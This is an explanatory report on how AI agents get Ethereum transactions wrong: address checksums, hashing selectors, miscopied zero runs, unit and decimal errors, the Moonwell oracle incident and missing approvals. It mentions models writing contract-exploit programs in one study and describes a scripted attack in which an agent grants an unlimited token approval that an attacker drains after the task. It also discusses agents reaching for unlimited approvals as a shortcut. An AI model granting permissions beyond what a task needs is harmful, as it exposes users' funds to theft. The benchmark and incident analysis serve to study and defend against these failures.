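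*ERC-55* (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016) uses the capitalisation of letters in an address as a checksum. Software writes the address in lowercase, hashes it with Keccak-256 and lines up the address's 40 digits with the first 40 digits of the hash. It then capitalises each letter in the address whose matching hash digit is 8 or higher. Anyone who receives the address can repeat the calculation and check that the capitals match.

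How often would a wrong address pass? A random digit is a numeral with probability 10/16, and numerals always pass. It is a letter with probability 6/16, and half of those will have the right case by luck. For all 40 digits the chance is

(10/16 + 3/16)^40 = (13/16)^40 ≈ 0.000247,

which is the 0.0247% that Ethereum's *ERC-55* gives. Alice's address does better than average because it has 18 letters, so a one-digit error passes about once in 260,000 times. One of the standard's test addresses has only six letters, and about one error in 64 would pass.

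The checksum depends on the capitalization of the written address. Calldata consists of bytes, which have no upper or lower case, so a model that writes raw calldata gets no protection. An address in all lowercase has no checksum either, and software generally accepts it. Ethereum's *ERC-7930*, which proposes a new address format, lists optional checking as a problem because it lets mistyped addresses through without the user noticing. It also lists the problem that an address doesn't indicate which chain it belongs to. A checksum also can't detect that a valid address belongs to someone other than Alice.

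### Computing the hashes

Selectors and checksums both depend on Keccak-256, which scrambles its input through 24 rounds of bit operations. The hash can't be approximated, so a model without a tool must either remember it or work through every round without a mistake. A model can remember the selector a9059cbb because it appears in a huge number of web pages and programs, but it can't remember the selector for a newly written function.

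Few studies test call encoding directly, but studies of related tasks have found encoding errors. In *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), models wrote programs that attack contracts. Many of the models got address checksums wrong and could not compute the hashes that checksums need.

Later models also wrote addresses with invalid checksums, which Solidity's compiler rejects. *SCDBench* (2026) gave models the bytecode of 600 real contracts, written out as a list of instructions, and asked them to reconstruct the source code. For two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, invalid addresses were the most common reason that code in the required format failed to compile, causing 34 of Opus's 94 failures and 67 of Codex's 143.

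When these two models saw the compiler's error message and had one chance to correct their code, they fixed 24 and 58 of these errors. The fixes don't show that the addresses were right, because the compiler's message supplies the correct capitals for whatever digits the model wrote. If the model had miscopied a digit, the correction would give the wrong address a valid checksum. A checksum is useful only if it comes with the address from a source the user trusts.

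*SCDBench* also tests models' memory for selectors. Each model normally got a list of signatures that might match the selectors in the bytecode. Without the list, GPT-5.3-Codex's score for recovering the contracts' functions fell from 0.827 to 0.430 on a sample of 60 contracts, where 1 is a perfect score. Two ordinary decompilers, which read selectors straight from the bytecode, scored above 0.99 for recovering the selectors alone.

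The obvious remedy is to let the model run code, since a few lines can compute any of these hashes. But the code must use the right hash function, Keccak-256. Python's standard library offers SHA3-256, which is closely related but pads its input differently and so gives a completely different selector.

The model also has to decide to use the tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied that decision in six open models. By default the models called tools too often, but for encoding, an unnecessary call is safer than a missed one. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. An operator who tries to save money this way may find that the model writes function selectors from memory instead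 of calling the tool.

### Copying the digits

An agent has to copy the recipient's address from the request, and often a string of calldata from one tool to another. A language model has no copy command and generates its output token by token, so it can make mistakes when copying.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but they often wrote too much or stopped too early when a string contained long runs of one letter. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an extreme example from this work, in which Qwen3.5 was asked to copy 300 identical characters and wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

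Models probably miscount long runs of zeros because of how they copy text. A model can look at the last few characters it wrote, find the same characters in the source and write whatever comes next. This works for random text, where a short sequence rarely occurs twice. In a run of zeros, every position looks the same, so the model has to keep track of how many it has written. Models also read text in chunks called tokens, so they aren't counting single characters. A run of 300 identical letters can become 75 identical tokens of four letters each.

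Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found a similar weakness with repeated patterns. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. In a separate test at a fixed length, it also fell as the strings became more repetitive. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the task did not fix the problem. Wen and colleagues also examined a small model they had trained themselves, which copied using a mixture of matching the surrounding text and tracking its position.

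Neither team tested calldata, which combines the easy case with the hard one. An address is close to random, so a recent model will probably copy it correctly, but the padding is the kind of repetitive text that causes errors. The longest run in the transfer to Alice is only 58 zeros, near the short end of what Guo and colleagues tried, so I don't expect a current model to fail on it often. I think errors are more likely in a nested router call with thousands of digits. The likely error there is a miscounted run of zeros, which usually shifts everything after it and makes the call revert.

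### OpenBlock's tests

OpenBlock Labs published the first measurements of the whole task in June 2025. They gave nine models requests such as "Send 1 ETH to vitalik.eth" and a token transfer from Ethereum to the Avalanche blockchain. Each model had to return a transaction ready to broadcast. The models could search the web, look up ABIs on Etherscan, query the blockchain and run Python, so they had what they needed to compute a hash.

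The rubric gave 10 points for valid JSON, 18 for the `to` and `value` fields and 72 for `data`. OpenBlock also reported how often each field was correct, in percent:

| Part of the answer | Claude 4 | Claude 3.7 | o3 | o3-mini | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `data` | 35.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| `to` | 60.8 | 60.8 | 76.5 | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| `value` | 78.4 | 68.6 | 94.1 | 86.3 | 39.2 |
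| Valid JSON | 94.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 56.9 |
| Whole transaction | 35.3 | 31.4 | 29.4 | 13.7 | 7.8 |

OpenBlock's text gives the number of requests as 50, but the reported percentages fit 51, since 50 requests would make every percentage an even whole number. Claude 4 therefore got 18 requests right and o3 got 15, a difference too small to be strong evidence that Claude 4 is better. With so few requests, Claude 4's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

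OpenBlock concluded that most failures occur in calldata encoding. `data` was the hardest field, and for Claude 4 the number of correct transactions equals the number with correct calldata. But in a token transfer, `data` also contains the recipient and the amount. A model that chose the wrong amount or the wrong function would therefore get `data` wrong even if it encoded that choice correctly, and the test can't separate these mistakes from encoding errors. The `value` field was easier partly because it is zero in a token transfer.

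Comparing transactions with a single canonical answer makes the models look worse than they were. One request names Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between chains. Its transfer function includes a serial number that the sender can choose freely, so a correct transaction can fail to match the canonical answer. Wormhole also needs an approval before it can take the tokens, so an agent that sensibly sent the approval first would lose the points.

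OpenBlock also found that tools raised the average rubric score from 41.2 to 64.5. Without partial credit for calldata, even Claude 4 would have averaged below 50, so the 64.5 probably includes some partial credit. But on the chain, one wrong digit in Alice's address loses the whole payment, even if the rest of the calldata is right.

The successor, OpenBlock's *TxnBench*, has more cases (500) and is closer to what users care about. The models receive the relevant ABIs and the wallet's balances and allowances, and OpenBlock runs their transactions on a forked chain. To pass, a transaction must score at least 80% on each of four criteria: correctness, safety, efficiency and robustness. GPT-5 passed 42% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 38%. OpenBlock attributed 34% of failures to errors in decimals, 28% to missing safety limits and 22% to incorrect encoding. If GPT-5's failures followed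 that pattern, encoding errors caused about 13% of its transactions to fail.

GPT-5's pass rate rose to 67% when it could simulate its transaction, read the reason for a revert and try again. We expect this to help most with encoding errors, since they often cause the transaction to revert.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. OpenBlock's page has no date, reports on seven models but names only four, and one of those, "Llama 4 405B", does not match any model Meta is known to have released. The rise from 35% to 42% between the two tests is weak evidence of progress, because the tasks, the help given to the models and the scoring all changed. Developers have since replaced every model in both tests, and the later evidence on hashing and copying comes from related tasks.

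### What a library leaves

No model needs to write calldata by hand. A library such as ethers.js works out the selector, the padding and every offset and length, and it rejects decimals in whole-number fields and addresses with bad checksums. Using a library avoids encoding errors in the narrow sense, provided that its output goes straight to the signing software and the model doesn't have to copy it.

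But the library encodes whatever it receives. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to sell a token for ether, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose `swapExactETHForTokens`, which sells ether for a token. It also wrote the amounts as decimals in whole-number fields, so an encoder would reject the answer. Even with whole numbers, the call would have reverted, because the model supplied five arguments and the real function takes four. If a more capable model had chosen the same wrong function but supplied the right four arguments and attached some ether, it would have bought the token that the user wanted to sell.

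*TxnBench* gives another example, in which models apply the conventions of one version of Uniswap to the next or ignore the fee levels that distinguish its pools. OpenBlock attributes 16% of failures to such misunderstandings. A library will correctly encode a call written for the old version and send it to a contract that lacks that function.

A library also doesn't prevent an agent from confusing `approve` with `transfer`, swapping two arguments of the same type, or using a valid address that belongs to a stranger. Transactions with these errors can succeed on the chain. A library therefore makes errors much rarer overall, but it mostly removes those that would have reverted, so a larger share of the remaining errors are silent. The models in Pan and colleagues' test still made silent errors, even though a program did all the encoding.

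The library also can't check that an amount matches what the user intended. If the user wants to send 5 USDC and the model passes 5 as the amount, the library will encode a valid payment of 0.000005 USDC.

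## Errors in amounts and units

Every token amount in a transaction has to be a whole number of base units. For a token with d decimals, software converts a displayed amount A like this:

base units = A × 10^d

USDC has 6 decimals, wrapped bitcoin (a token that stands for bitcoin on Ethereum) has 8, and ether and most tokens have 18. Whoever writes the contract chooses the number, and it can differ between chains for what looks like the same token. USDT, another dollar token, has 6 decimals on Ethereum and 18 on BNB Smart Chain, where Yang and colleagues run their benchmark. An agent can create a transaction without looking up the number, and the contract can't check which number the agent used.

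Four mistakes can put a wrong amount into an otherwise correct transaction:

| Mistake | Request | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | Send 5 USDC | 5 × 10^18 base units, as if USDC had 18 decimals |
| Wrong quantity | Send 15% of my BNB | 15 BNB |
| Wrong currency | Sell $500 of ether | 500 ether |
| Lost precision | Send 1.49 wrapped bitcoin | 1 wrapped bitcoin |

Errors in decimals were the largest cause of failure in *TxnBench*. If GPT-5's failures followed the overall pattern, these errors caused about a fifth of its transactions to fail. OpenBlock did not report how many of the wrong amounts were too large or too small, although that largely determines what the user loses.

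### Too large or too small

If a token has d decimals and the agent uses e instead, a transfer meant to send A tokens will send A × 10^(e − d). An agent that treats USDC, which has 6 decimals, as having 18 turns a payment of 5 USDC into 5 trillion USDC. No wallet holds that much, so the transfer reverts. The opposite mistake is worse because the transfer succeeds. DAI, another dollar token, has 18 decimals, and an agent that uses 6 when paying Alice 5 DAI will send her 0.000000000005 DAI, which is effectively nothing.

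The result also depends on which field contains the wrong number. The table assumes the number is off by a factor of 10^12, the difference between 6 and 18 decimals.

| Field | Far too large | Far too small |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a transfer | Reverts, because the wallet doesn't hold enough | Succeeds and pays almost nothing |
| Allowance in an approval | Succeeds and permits the spender to take every token of that kind | Succeeds, but the later swap reverts |
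| Amount to sell in a swap | Reverts | Reverts if the minimum output is right, and otherwise sells almost nothing |
| Minimum output of a swap | Reverts, because no pool can pay that much | Succeeds with no protection against a bad price |

Token contracts don't check approvals against the wallet's balance, so an agent that approves 500 USDC using 18 decimals instead of 6 gives the router permission to take 500 trillion. The swap then takes the intended 500, and everything looks normal. The rest of the allowance stays in place, and anyone who later finds a flaw in the router may be able to use it to take any USDC that arrives in the wallet. Many exchanges' websites ask for unlimited allowances anyway, so this mistake often leaves users no worse off than if they had used one of those sites.

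A minimum output that is too small is the hardest error to notice. For the swap of 500 USDC, the minimum should be 198,000,000,000,000,000 wei, or 0.198 ether. If the agent uses USDC's 6 decimals instead of ether's 18, it writes 198,000 wei, and the router would accept a payout of 0.000000000000198 ether. The user still gets about 0.2 ether if the price holds steady. The missing protection matters only when the price changes, either through normal trading or because somebody manipulates it.

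A correct minimum output can catch a mistake in the amount to sell, because a tiny sale can't produce the required output. The check fails if the agent makes the same unit error in both numbers. Suppose an agent swaps 500 DAI for ether and uses 6 decimals instead of 18 for both amounts. It offers 0.0000000005 DAI and asks for at least 198,000 wei. At 2,500 DAI per ether, that much DAI is worth 200,000 wei, so the swap passes the price check and trades almost nothing.

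The balance check is much less likely to catch smaller errors. If an agent treats USDC as having 8 decimals, the payment is only 100 times too large. An agent asked to send Alice 5 USDC from a wallet holding 500 would send her all of it.

### Where the wrong scale comes from

An agent can use the wrong number of decimals for a token, fail to convert an amount to the token's smallest unit, or convert an amount that another program will convert again. If the agent and the other program both convert a payment of 5 USDC, the transaction specifies a transfer of 5 million USDC.

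In ethers.js, the helper `parseUnits` converts a displayed amount to base units and assumes 18 decimals unless the script specifies another number. USDC has 6 decimals, so a model that leaves the number out will write USDC amounts that are far too large. A payment of that size reverts because it exceeds the sender's balance, but an approval succeeds and lets the spender take more than intended.

Answer formats can also mix units. Pan and colleagues require every token amount to be a whole number of base units, but the value sent with the call to be a decimal number of ether. A swap of 0.0534 ether therefore has `0.0534` in one field and a 28-digit minimum output in another. On the chain both are whole numbers, so the program that builds the transaction has to convert the first and leave the second unchanged.

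A model that writes the digits itself can also get them wrong. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the usual way of dividing text into tokens splits numbers according to which digits often occurred together in the training text. The pieces need not line up with thousands or millions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested became worse at addition as the numbers got longer. The two main errors were misalignment, in which a model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding, and mistakes in borderline carries. Together they made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

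A wrong-scale error also shifts a number by one place, so the mechanism may be similar. But converting units involves no addition, and these models date from 2025. The study supports having a program do the conversion, but it doesn't show how often a current model would get one wrong.

### Intent2Tx's amounts, digit by digit

Pan and colleagues print several answers in full, so readers can check the numbers. The address book they gave the models listed the addresses of common tokens but not their decimals, and the models had no tools to look up the decimals. A model therefore had to recall or infer that USDC has 6 decimals.

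In Pan and colleagues' test, the model often didn't need to know how many decimals a token has. One item is a request to transfer 4.399312393802940721 LPT, and the reference amount is 4399312393802940721. They present this as a test of whether the model knows that LPT has 18 decimals, but the request shows all 18, so deleting the decimal point gives the right answer. "Send 5 USDC" is harder because the request doesn't show how many decimals USDC has.

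Llama 3.1 8B failed even the easy version by writing decimals in whole-number fields. The request was to sell 0.015874411512787778 units of a token for at least 1.654878062516271904 ether, and the model copied both numbers unchanged. A strict encoder rejects this answer, but a program that rounded the numbers down would be more dangerous, because it would turn the order into a sale of zero tokens for at least 1 wei.

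This request may itself contain a unit error. It implies a price of about 104 ether per token, which is possible but strange. Many tokens use 9 decimals, and if this one does, the trader actually sold 15.9 million tokens. To write the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to convert base units back into displayed amounts, and Pan and colleagues' instructions don't mention decimals.

Claude Opus 4.5 made a much less serious precision error. One of its items asks for two transfers to the same address, one of 167.659520753773760851 Bounce tokens and one of 15,107,747.49 SPELL. Opus wrote all 21 digits of the first amount correctly. For the second, it wrote 15107747 followed by 18 zeros, which has the right scale but omits the .49.

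The original trader had sent 15,107,747.493136224938278790 SPELL. Gemini dropped sixteen decimal places when it wrote the request, and Opus dropped the other two. The two transfers are independent and the first has no error, so the mistake doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' description of it as small discrepancies accumulating across steps. The loss is about three parts in 100 million, and each SPELL token costs a small fraction of a cent. The same error would be expensive with wrapped bitcoin, where dropping the .49 from a payment of 1.49 would withhold about a third of it.

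The most confusing item asks for a swap of 0.0534 ether for "at least 153.71M units" of a token. Claude Haiku 4.5's minimum differs from the reference, and neither fits the request:

| | Minimum, in base units | Digits | Tokens, if the token has 18 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, converted | 15371 and 22 zeros | 27 | 153.71 million |
| Reference | 1537119548300416251509265942 | 28 | 1,537.12 million |
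| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15371 and 24 zeros | 29 | 15,371 million |

Pan and colleagues don't say how many decimals the token has. The reference matches the request only if the token has 19 decimals, and Haiku's answer matches the request only if it has 20. Both would be very unusual. The reference comes from a real transaction, so it records the minimum the trader set. If the token has the usual 18 decimals, Gemini put the decimal point one place too far to the left when it wrote the request, and Haiku then wrote two zeros too many.

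Haiku's error is consistent with models' weakness with long runs of the same character. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes this weakness to the step between a model's internal representation and its output, but one answer from Haiku isn't enough to show that this caused the error.

On the chain, Haiku's swap would almost certainly revert, because Haiku set the minimum number of tokens at ten times the trader's. The test could not show this, because the router checks the deadline first and Haiku's had already passed.

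A model that followed the request exactly would have set a minimum one-tenth of the trader's, so the swap would have gone through even if the user got 90% fewer tokens than the trader was willing to accept. The test on the forked chain would still have counted that swap as correct.

### Fifteen percent and fifteen BNB

An agent can scale an amount correctly and still mistake a percentage for a number of tokens. Yang and colleagues give the example "Transfer 15% of my BNB balance", followed by an address. A correct script reads the balance, multiplies it by 15 and divides by 100. Some of the weaker models sent 15 BNB instead. That transaction is well formed, goes to the right address and executes.

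The order of the arithmetic also matters. Scripts handle base units as whole numbers, so a script that divides 15 by 100 before multiplying gets zero and transfers nothing.

What the user loses by the misreading depends on the balance:

| BNB in the wallet | 15% of it | Result of sending 15 BNB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | Reverts or never leaves the wallet |
| 20 | 3 | Overpays by 12 BNB |
| 100 | 15 | Correct by accident |
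| 1,000 | 150 | Underpays by 135 BNB |

Yang and colleagues start each test account with 100 BNB. If that balance is untouched, any percentage of it equals the same number of BNB, so the benchmark couldn't detect the mistake in the third row. They report that their checker did detect it, so setting up the account had presumably used some of the BNB. Since the checker tolerates a difference of 0.1%, the balance must have fallen below about 99.9 BNB. A starting balance of 40 BNB would make a much better test.

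Yang and colleagues don't report how many models made this mistake or how often. They do report how far the answers were from the correct result in all 10,700 runs of 20 models, and conclude that the outputs were "either exactly correct or catastrophically wrong". The result was exact in 65.5% of runs, and in another 0.7% it differed only by a rounding error of about a hundred-billionth of a percent. The rest scored zero.

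The transfer of 15 BNB doesn't fit that breakdown. Under the published scoring rules, it should earn 50 points out of 100 for executing and having the right recipient, yet its amount is off by much more than a rounding error. Either it scored zero or the analysis left it out. Still, if wrong amounts are usually wrong by a lot, even a crude limit on transfer size should stop many of the overpayments.

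Percentages also cause problems when they set a limit instead of an amount, such as a tolerance for price changes. These problems belong with missing price limits.

### Dollars, tokens and other currencies

People often think in dollars, but token contracts take amounts in their own tokens. One USDC is worth about a dollar, so an agent that ignores the difference will usually send about the right amount of USDC. The same agent will get "send Alice $500 in SPELL" wrong. If SPELL costs $0.0005, Alice should get a million tokens. An agent that sends 500 has paid her 25 cents, and the transaction still succeeds. With "sell $500 of ether", the same mistake would sell 500 ether, worth more than a million dollars, if the wallet held that much.

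To avoid this, the agent has to detect that the currencies differ and get a current price, which the request doesn't contain.

*ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from their own errors, gives an example from outside blockchains. A user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB (Chinese yuan), but the tool expected US dollars. The right value was $2,857.14, about a seventh of the number in the request. The agent noted the mismatch and the need for an exchange rate in its reasoning, but still had to correct the limit afterwards, before moving on to the user's next request. An agent can't correct a blockchain payment this way, so it needs to learn to notice such mistakes before acting.

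### Moonwell: a ratio used as a price

In February 2026, a unit error in code that a language model had worked on caused a large loss at Moonwell, a lending service on Base and other chains. The error was in a contract's configuration, not in a payment made by an agent, but it is the clearest case so far of a number in the wrong currency passing every check.

Moonwell's users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens against them. The contracts get their prices from an oracle, a contract that reports what each token is worth. One of the tokens is cbETH, which represents ether that Coinbase has staked for its customers. Each cbETH is worth a little more than one ether because it accumulates rewards. To get its price in dollars, the oracle has to multiply two numbers:

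1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH.

On 15 February, Moonwell activated an oracle change that left out the dollar price of ETH when calculating the price of cbETH. The oracle then reported cbETH's exchange rate with ETH, 1.12, as a price of $1.12.

If a borrower's collateral is worth too little, Moonwell lets anyone repay part of the debt and take collateral of corresponding value. At the false price, a bot could repay about a dollar and take one cbETH, worth $2,200. Bots took 1,096 cbETH this way, worth roughly $2.4 million. Some users also deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price.

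According to Rekt News' *Moonwell*, the unpaid loans came to $1,779,044.83 in eleven tokens, including $1.03 million in cbETH. Most headlines used this bad debt figure, but it doesn't measure what the borrowers lost. MEXC reported that Moonwell's later recovery plan put the net loss of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. The plan proposed to pay them about $310,000 immediately and the rest over twelve months from future income.

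Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH almost to zero. But bots could still take collateral from existing borrowers. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together lasted five days, and Moonwell could not skip them.

### Who was to blame

The change came from a human contributor, and its record lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. In a 17 February post reproduced by ForkLog, Pashov, a smart contract auditor, wrote that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code". Pashov also said that a person is behind the AI and checks its work.

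In its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell wrote that the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate" and called this a misconfiguration. Protos also quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who argued that automated tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI writes the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible.

The best evidence about Claude's part is Rekt News's list of the changes Claude made. These include handling of one kind of number, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that prices are greater than zero. The list does not include the faulty cbETH price, so it does not support Rekt News's conclusion that "the AI made the error". We know that Claude worked on the change and did not flag the fault. Another AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, reviewed the files and also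 missed it, as did the human reviewers. The proposal then passed with 99.1% of the vote.

One item on the list is a test Claude added to check that the price was positive. A price of $1.12 passes, because the test would catch a wrong sign but not a wrong unit. To catch the unit error, somebody had to compare the price with an outside source, such as the price of cbETH on any exchange.

In *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the OECD classifies the case as an AI incident because of Claude's role in the code, but accepts that a human developer could have made the same mistake. Moonwell's history supports that caution, since wrong prices left it with $5.4 million of bad debt in October and November 2025, before this code change existed.

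The case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own wallet, fits better under mistaken beliefs about what a wallet holds, although press reports often call it a decimal error too.

### People make the same mistakes

In October 2025, Paxos, which issues PayPal's dollar token PYUSD, meant to create 300 million of the tokens but created 300 trillion. That is about twice the world's annual economic output in dollars. American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error* reports that Paxos called it "an internal technical error" and said customers' funds were safe.

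The likely cause is a double conversion. As Falk, in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, points out, the amount was too large by a factor of exactly a million, and PYUSD has 6 decimals. An employee who expected to enter base units would have typed 300,000,000,000,000. If the software expected whole tokens, it would have multiplied that by a million again. Paxos hasn't published its software, so this remains an inference, but it is hard to think of another explanation that gives the same factor. (Units are treacherous even in hindsight: the title of Falk's article is itself off by a factor of 100.)

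An ordinary transfer of 300 trillion tokens would have reverted, because no account held that many. Creating tokens doesn't require an existing balance, so this transaction succeeded, just as an oversized approval does. Falk suggests a limit on how many tokens the contract can create at once, or a warning when someone tries to create more PYUSD than there are dollars in circulation.

On 6 February 2026, Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, paid out small cash prizes in the wrong currency. The prizes should have totalled 620,000 won, about $425, according to Tom's Hardware. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports that an employee entered "BTC" as the unit instead of won, and 249 people received a total of 620,000 bitcoins. As at Moonwell, the number was right but the unit was wrong, and the payout was worth about $44 billion.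 Bithumb held only about a fifteenth as many bitcoins as it had credited. Some winners sold at once, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange fell by 17%.

Both companies undid most of the damage quickly. Paxos destroyed the extra tokens after 22 minutes. It could do this because it controls PYUSD's supply and had created the tokens in its own wallet. Bithumb's payout existed only in its internal database, so it was able to freeze the accounts within 35 minutes. The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users* reports that Bithumb had recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins by the next day. The remaining 0.3% was worth about $130 million. Someone whose agent sends 500 USDC instead of 5 doesn't control the token's supply or the recipient's account, so they can only ask for the money back.

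## Missing prerequisite steps

A prerequisite is a condition that must hold on the chain before a transaction can succeed. A swap with the correct encoding and amounts will still revert if the router doesn't have permission to take the tokens. An earlier transaction grants that permission, so the omission isn't visible in the swap's calldata. The agent has to know which conditions a call needs, check which ones already hold on the chain, and send transactions to meet the rest.

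A swap can go through without a price limit, so the limit is not a prerequisite in this sense. Kumar and colleagues count it among the safety conditions.

### The main kinds

| Prerequisite | Example | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | The router may take 500 USDC | The swap reverts |
| Balance | The wallet holds 500 USDC | The swap reverts |
| Fee money | The wallet has ether for gas | The network doesn't accept the transaction |
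| Right network | The exchange's contract is on the chain that receives the transaction | The call can succeed and do nothing |
| Wrapped token | The wallet has exchanged ether for wrapped ether, for a contract that accepts only tokens | The call reverts |
| Order | The approval executes before the swap | The swap reverts |

The wrong network is the dangerous one, because it can produce a silent error. The others normally stop the transaction.

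An agent can also undo a prerequisite that was met when it started. If a user asks it to sell all of a wallet's ether for USDC, and it keeps only enough ether to pay the fee for that swap, the wallet can't send the USDC until somebody sends it more ether.

The *ERC-20 Contract Walk-Through* explains that an allowance is zero by default and that anybody can look it up. Reading an allowance requires no transaction or fee.

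### The USDC swap with and without its approval

Suppose a wallet holds 500 USDC and the router has no allowance. A correct agent sends two transactions:

| After | USDC in the wallet | Router's allowance | Ether received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | About 0.2 |

During the swap, the USDC contract checks the allowance, moves the 500 USDC to the pool and reduces the allowance to zero.

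If the agent leaves out the approval, the router's allowance is zero, so the USDC transfer reverts and the rest of the swap reverts with it. The wallet still has its 500 USDC. An old allowance of 300 USDC would also make the swap revert, because the router doesn't sell part of the amount.

If a swap fails because the agent skipped the approval, the agent's owner loses only the fee. With ether at $2,500, a failed call that uses 50,000 units of gas costs 12.5 cents at 1 gwei per unit and $25 at 200 gwei. Often there is no fee, because wallet software usually estimates the gas by simulating the call and reports the failure before anyone signs. The agent can then add the approval and send the swap again.

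### Tokens that need a reset first

Some tokens need a third transaction. CodeHawks' *Approve zero first* (2023) points out that USDT's `approve` function reverts when changing one nonzero allowance to another. If the router still has an allowance of 100 USDT from an earlier trade, an agent that wants to sell 500 must set the allowance to zero, then to 500, and then swap. An agent that treats USDT like USDC will send an approval that reverts, then a swap that reverts because the allowance is still 100.

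Setting a token allowance to zero before changing it protects against a trick with transaction order. Suppose a user has given a dishonest spender an allowance of 500 and wants to reduce it to 300. The spender sees the new approval waiting in the public pool, takes the 500 before that approval executes, and then takes another 300. The token standard, on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, advises wallet interfaces to reset the allowance first, but doesn't make token contracts enforce this. The user also has to check that the spender took nothing before the reset, and an agent that sends both approvals at once skips that check.

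Speedrun Ethereum's *ERC20 Approve Pattern* gives code for the usual remedy, which reads the allowance and resets it to zero only if it isn't zero. This code belongs in a transaction builder, so that the model doesn't have to identify which tokens require the reset.

### Half-finished workflows

A revert undoes one transaction but not the ones before it, so a longer workflow that fails partway can leave the user holding an asset they didn't ask for.

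Yang and colleagues give the example "Swap BNB for CAKE, add CAKE-BNB liquidity, then stake the LP tokens." CAKE is the token of PancakeSwap, an exchange on BNB Smart Chain. Adding liquidity means depositing both tokens in a pool that other people trade against. The depositor receives LP tokens as a receipt and can stake them in another contract to earn rewards. If the agent swaps but can't add the liquidity, the user is left holding CAKE, whose price may fall. On an exchange that charges 0.3% per trade, swapping into CAKE and back costs about 0.6%, plus gas. If only the staking fails, the user has the deposit but not the rewards.

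When a missing step makes a transaction revert, the delay can cost the user money. If the transaction was supposed to repay a loan, the lending service may sell the borrower's collateral before the agent notices the failure. The agent may also misjudge what the wallet has already done, restart the workflow from the beginning and repeat a payment that had gone through.

An abandoned workflow can also leave an allowance in place. If the approval succeeds but the agent gives up on the swap, the router still has permission to spend the approved tokens.

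### Unlimited approvals as a quick fix

When a swap reverts for lack of an allowance, the easiest fix is an unlimited approval, which sets the allowance to the largest number the field can hold, 2^256 − 1. The agent doesn't have to calculate an amount, and later swaps of the same token through the same router won't revert for this reason. But the permission remains after the task ends, as it does with an oversized allowance caused by a unit error.

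People have used the same shortcut for years: *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of approval transactions on Ethereum were unlimited. Uniswap's older exchange accounted for 35% of all approvals, and 94% of those were unlimited. The study classed 22.4% of users as high risk because they still held tokens that another contract had permission to take. It classed wallets with an allowance but no tokens as low risk, although a malicious spender could take new tokens as soon as they arrived.

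An unlimited approval loses money only if somebody abuses it. Speedrun Ethereum cites ConcentricFi, which lost $1.72 million in 2024 after attackers gained control of its upgradeable contracts. Users were then advised to revoke their approvals. *Proof-Gated Signing* includes a scripted attack in which the agent grants an unlimited approval, the task ends normally, and the attacker takes the tokens afterwards, so checking the wallet's balances at the end of the task would not reveal the problem.

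An approval for exactly 500 USDC avoids most of this, because the swap uses it up. The next trade then needs another approval, with its own fee.

### How EVM-QuestBench tests workflows

The most detailed test of multi-step transactions is EVM-QuestBench, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It has 45 workflows of two to six steps and 62 single-action tasks, including transfers, approvals, swaps, staking and lookups.

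On the forked chain, the test account holds 100 BNB and various tokens, LP tokens and NFTs. The runner restores this state before every task, so one task can't affect the next. It also draws new amounts each time and inserts them into one of several wordings of the request. The 10,700 runs come from five rounds with each of the 20 models.

For a single action, the model gets one attempt and must return exactly one transaction. A validator, a program that checks the result on the fork, typically gives:

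- 30 points if the transaction succeeds
- 20 points for the right contract
- 20 points for the right function
- 30 points for the right change in balances or allowances

In a workflow, the model first writes a plan. It then sends one transaction or query at a time, sees the result and can try again. The validator checks only the final state. If that is wrong the score is zero, and otherwise it is

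100 × min(1, optimal steps / rounds used).

Queries and failed attempts count as rounds. A model that completes a three-step workflow but first uses a round to read the allowance gets 75 points. That query is free on a real chain, and users should want models to make it, but the formula penalises it.

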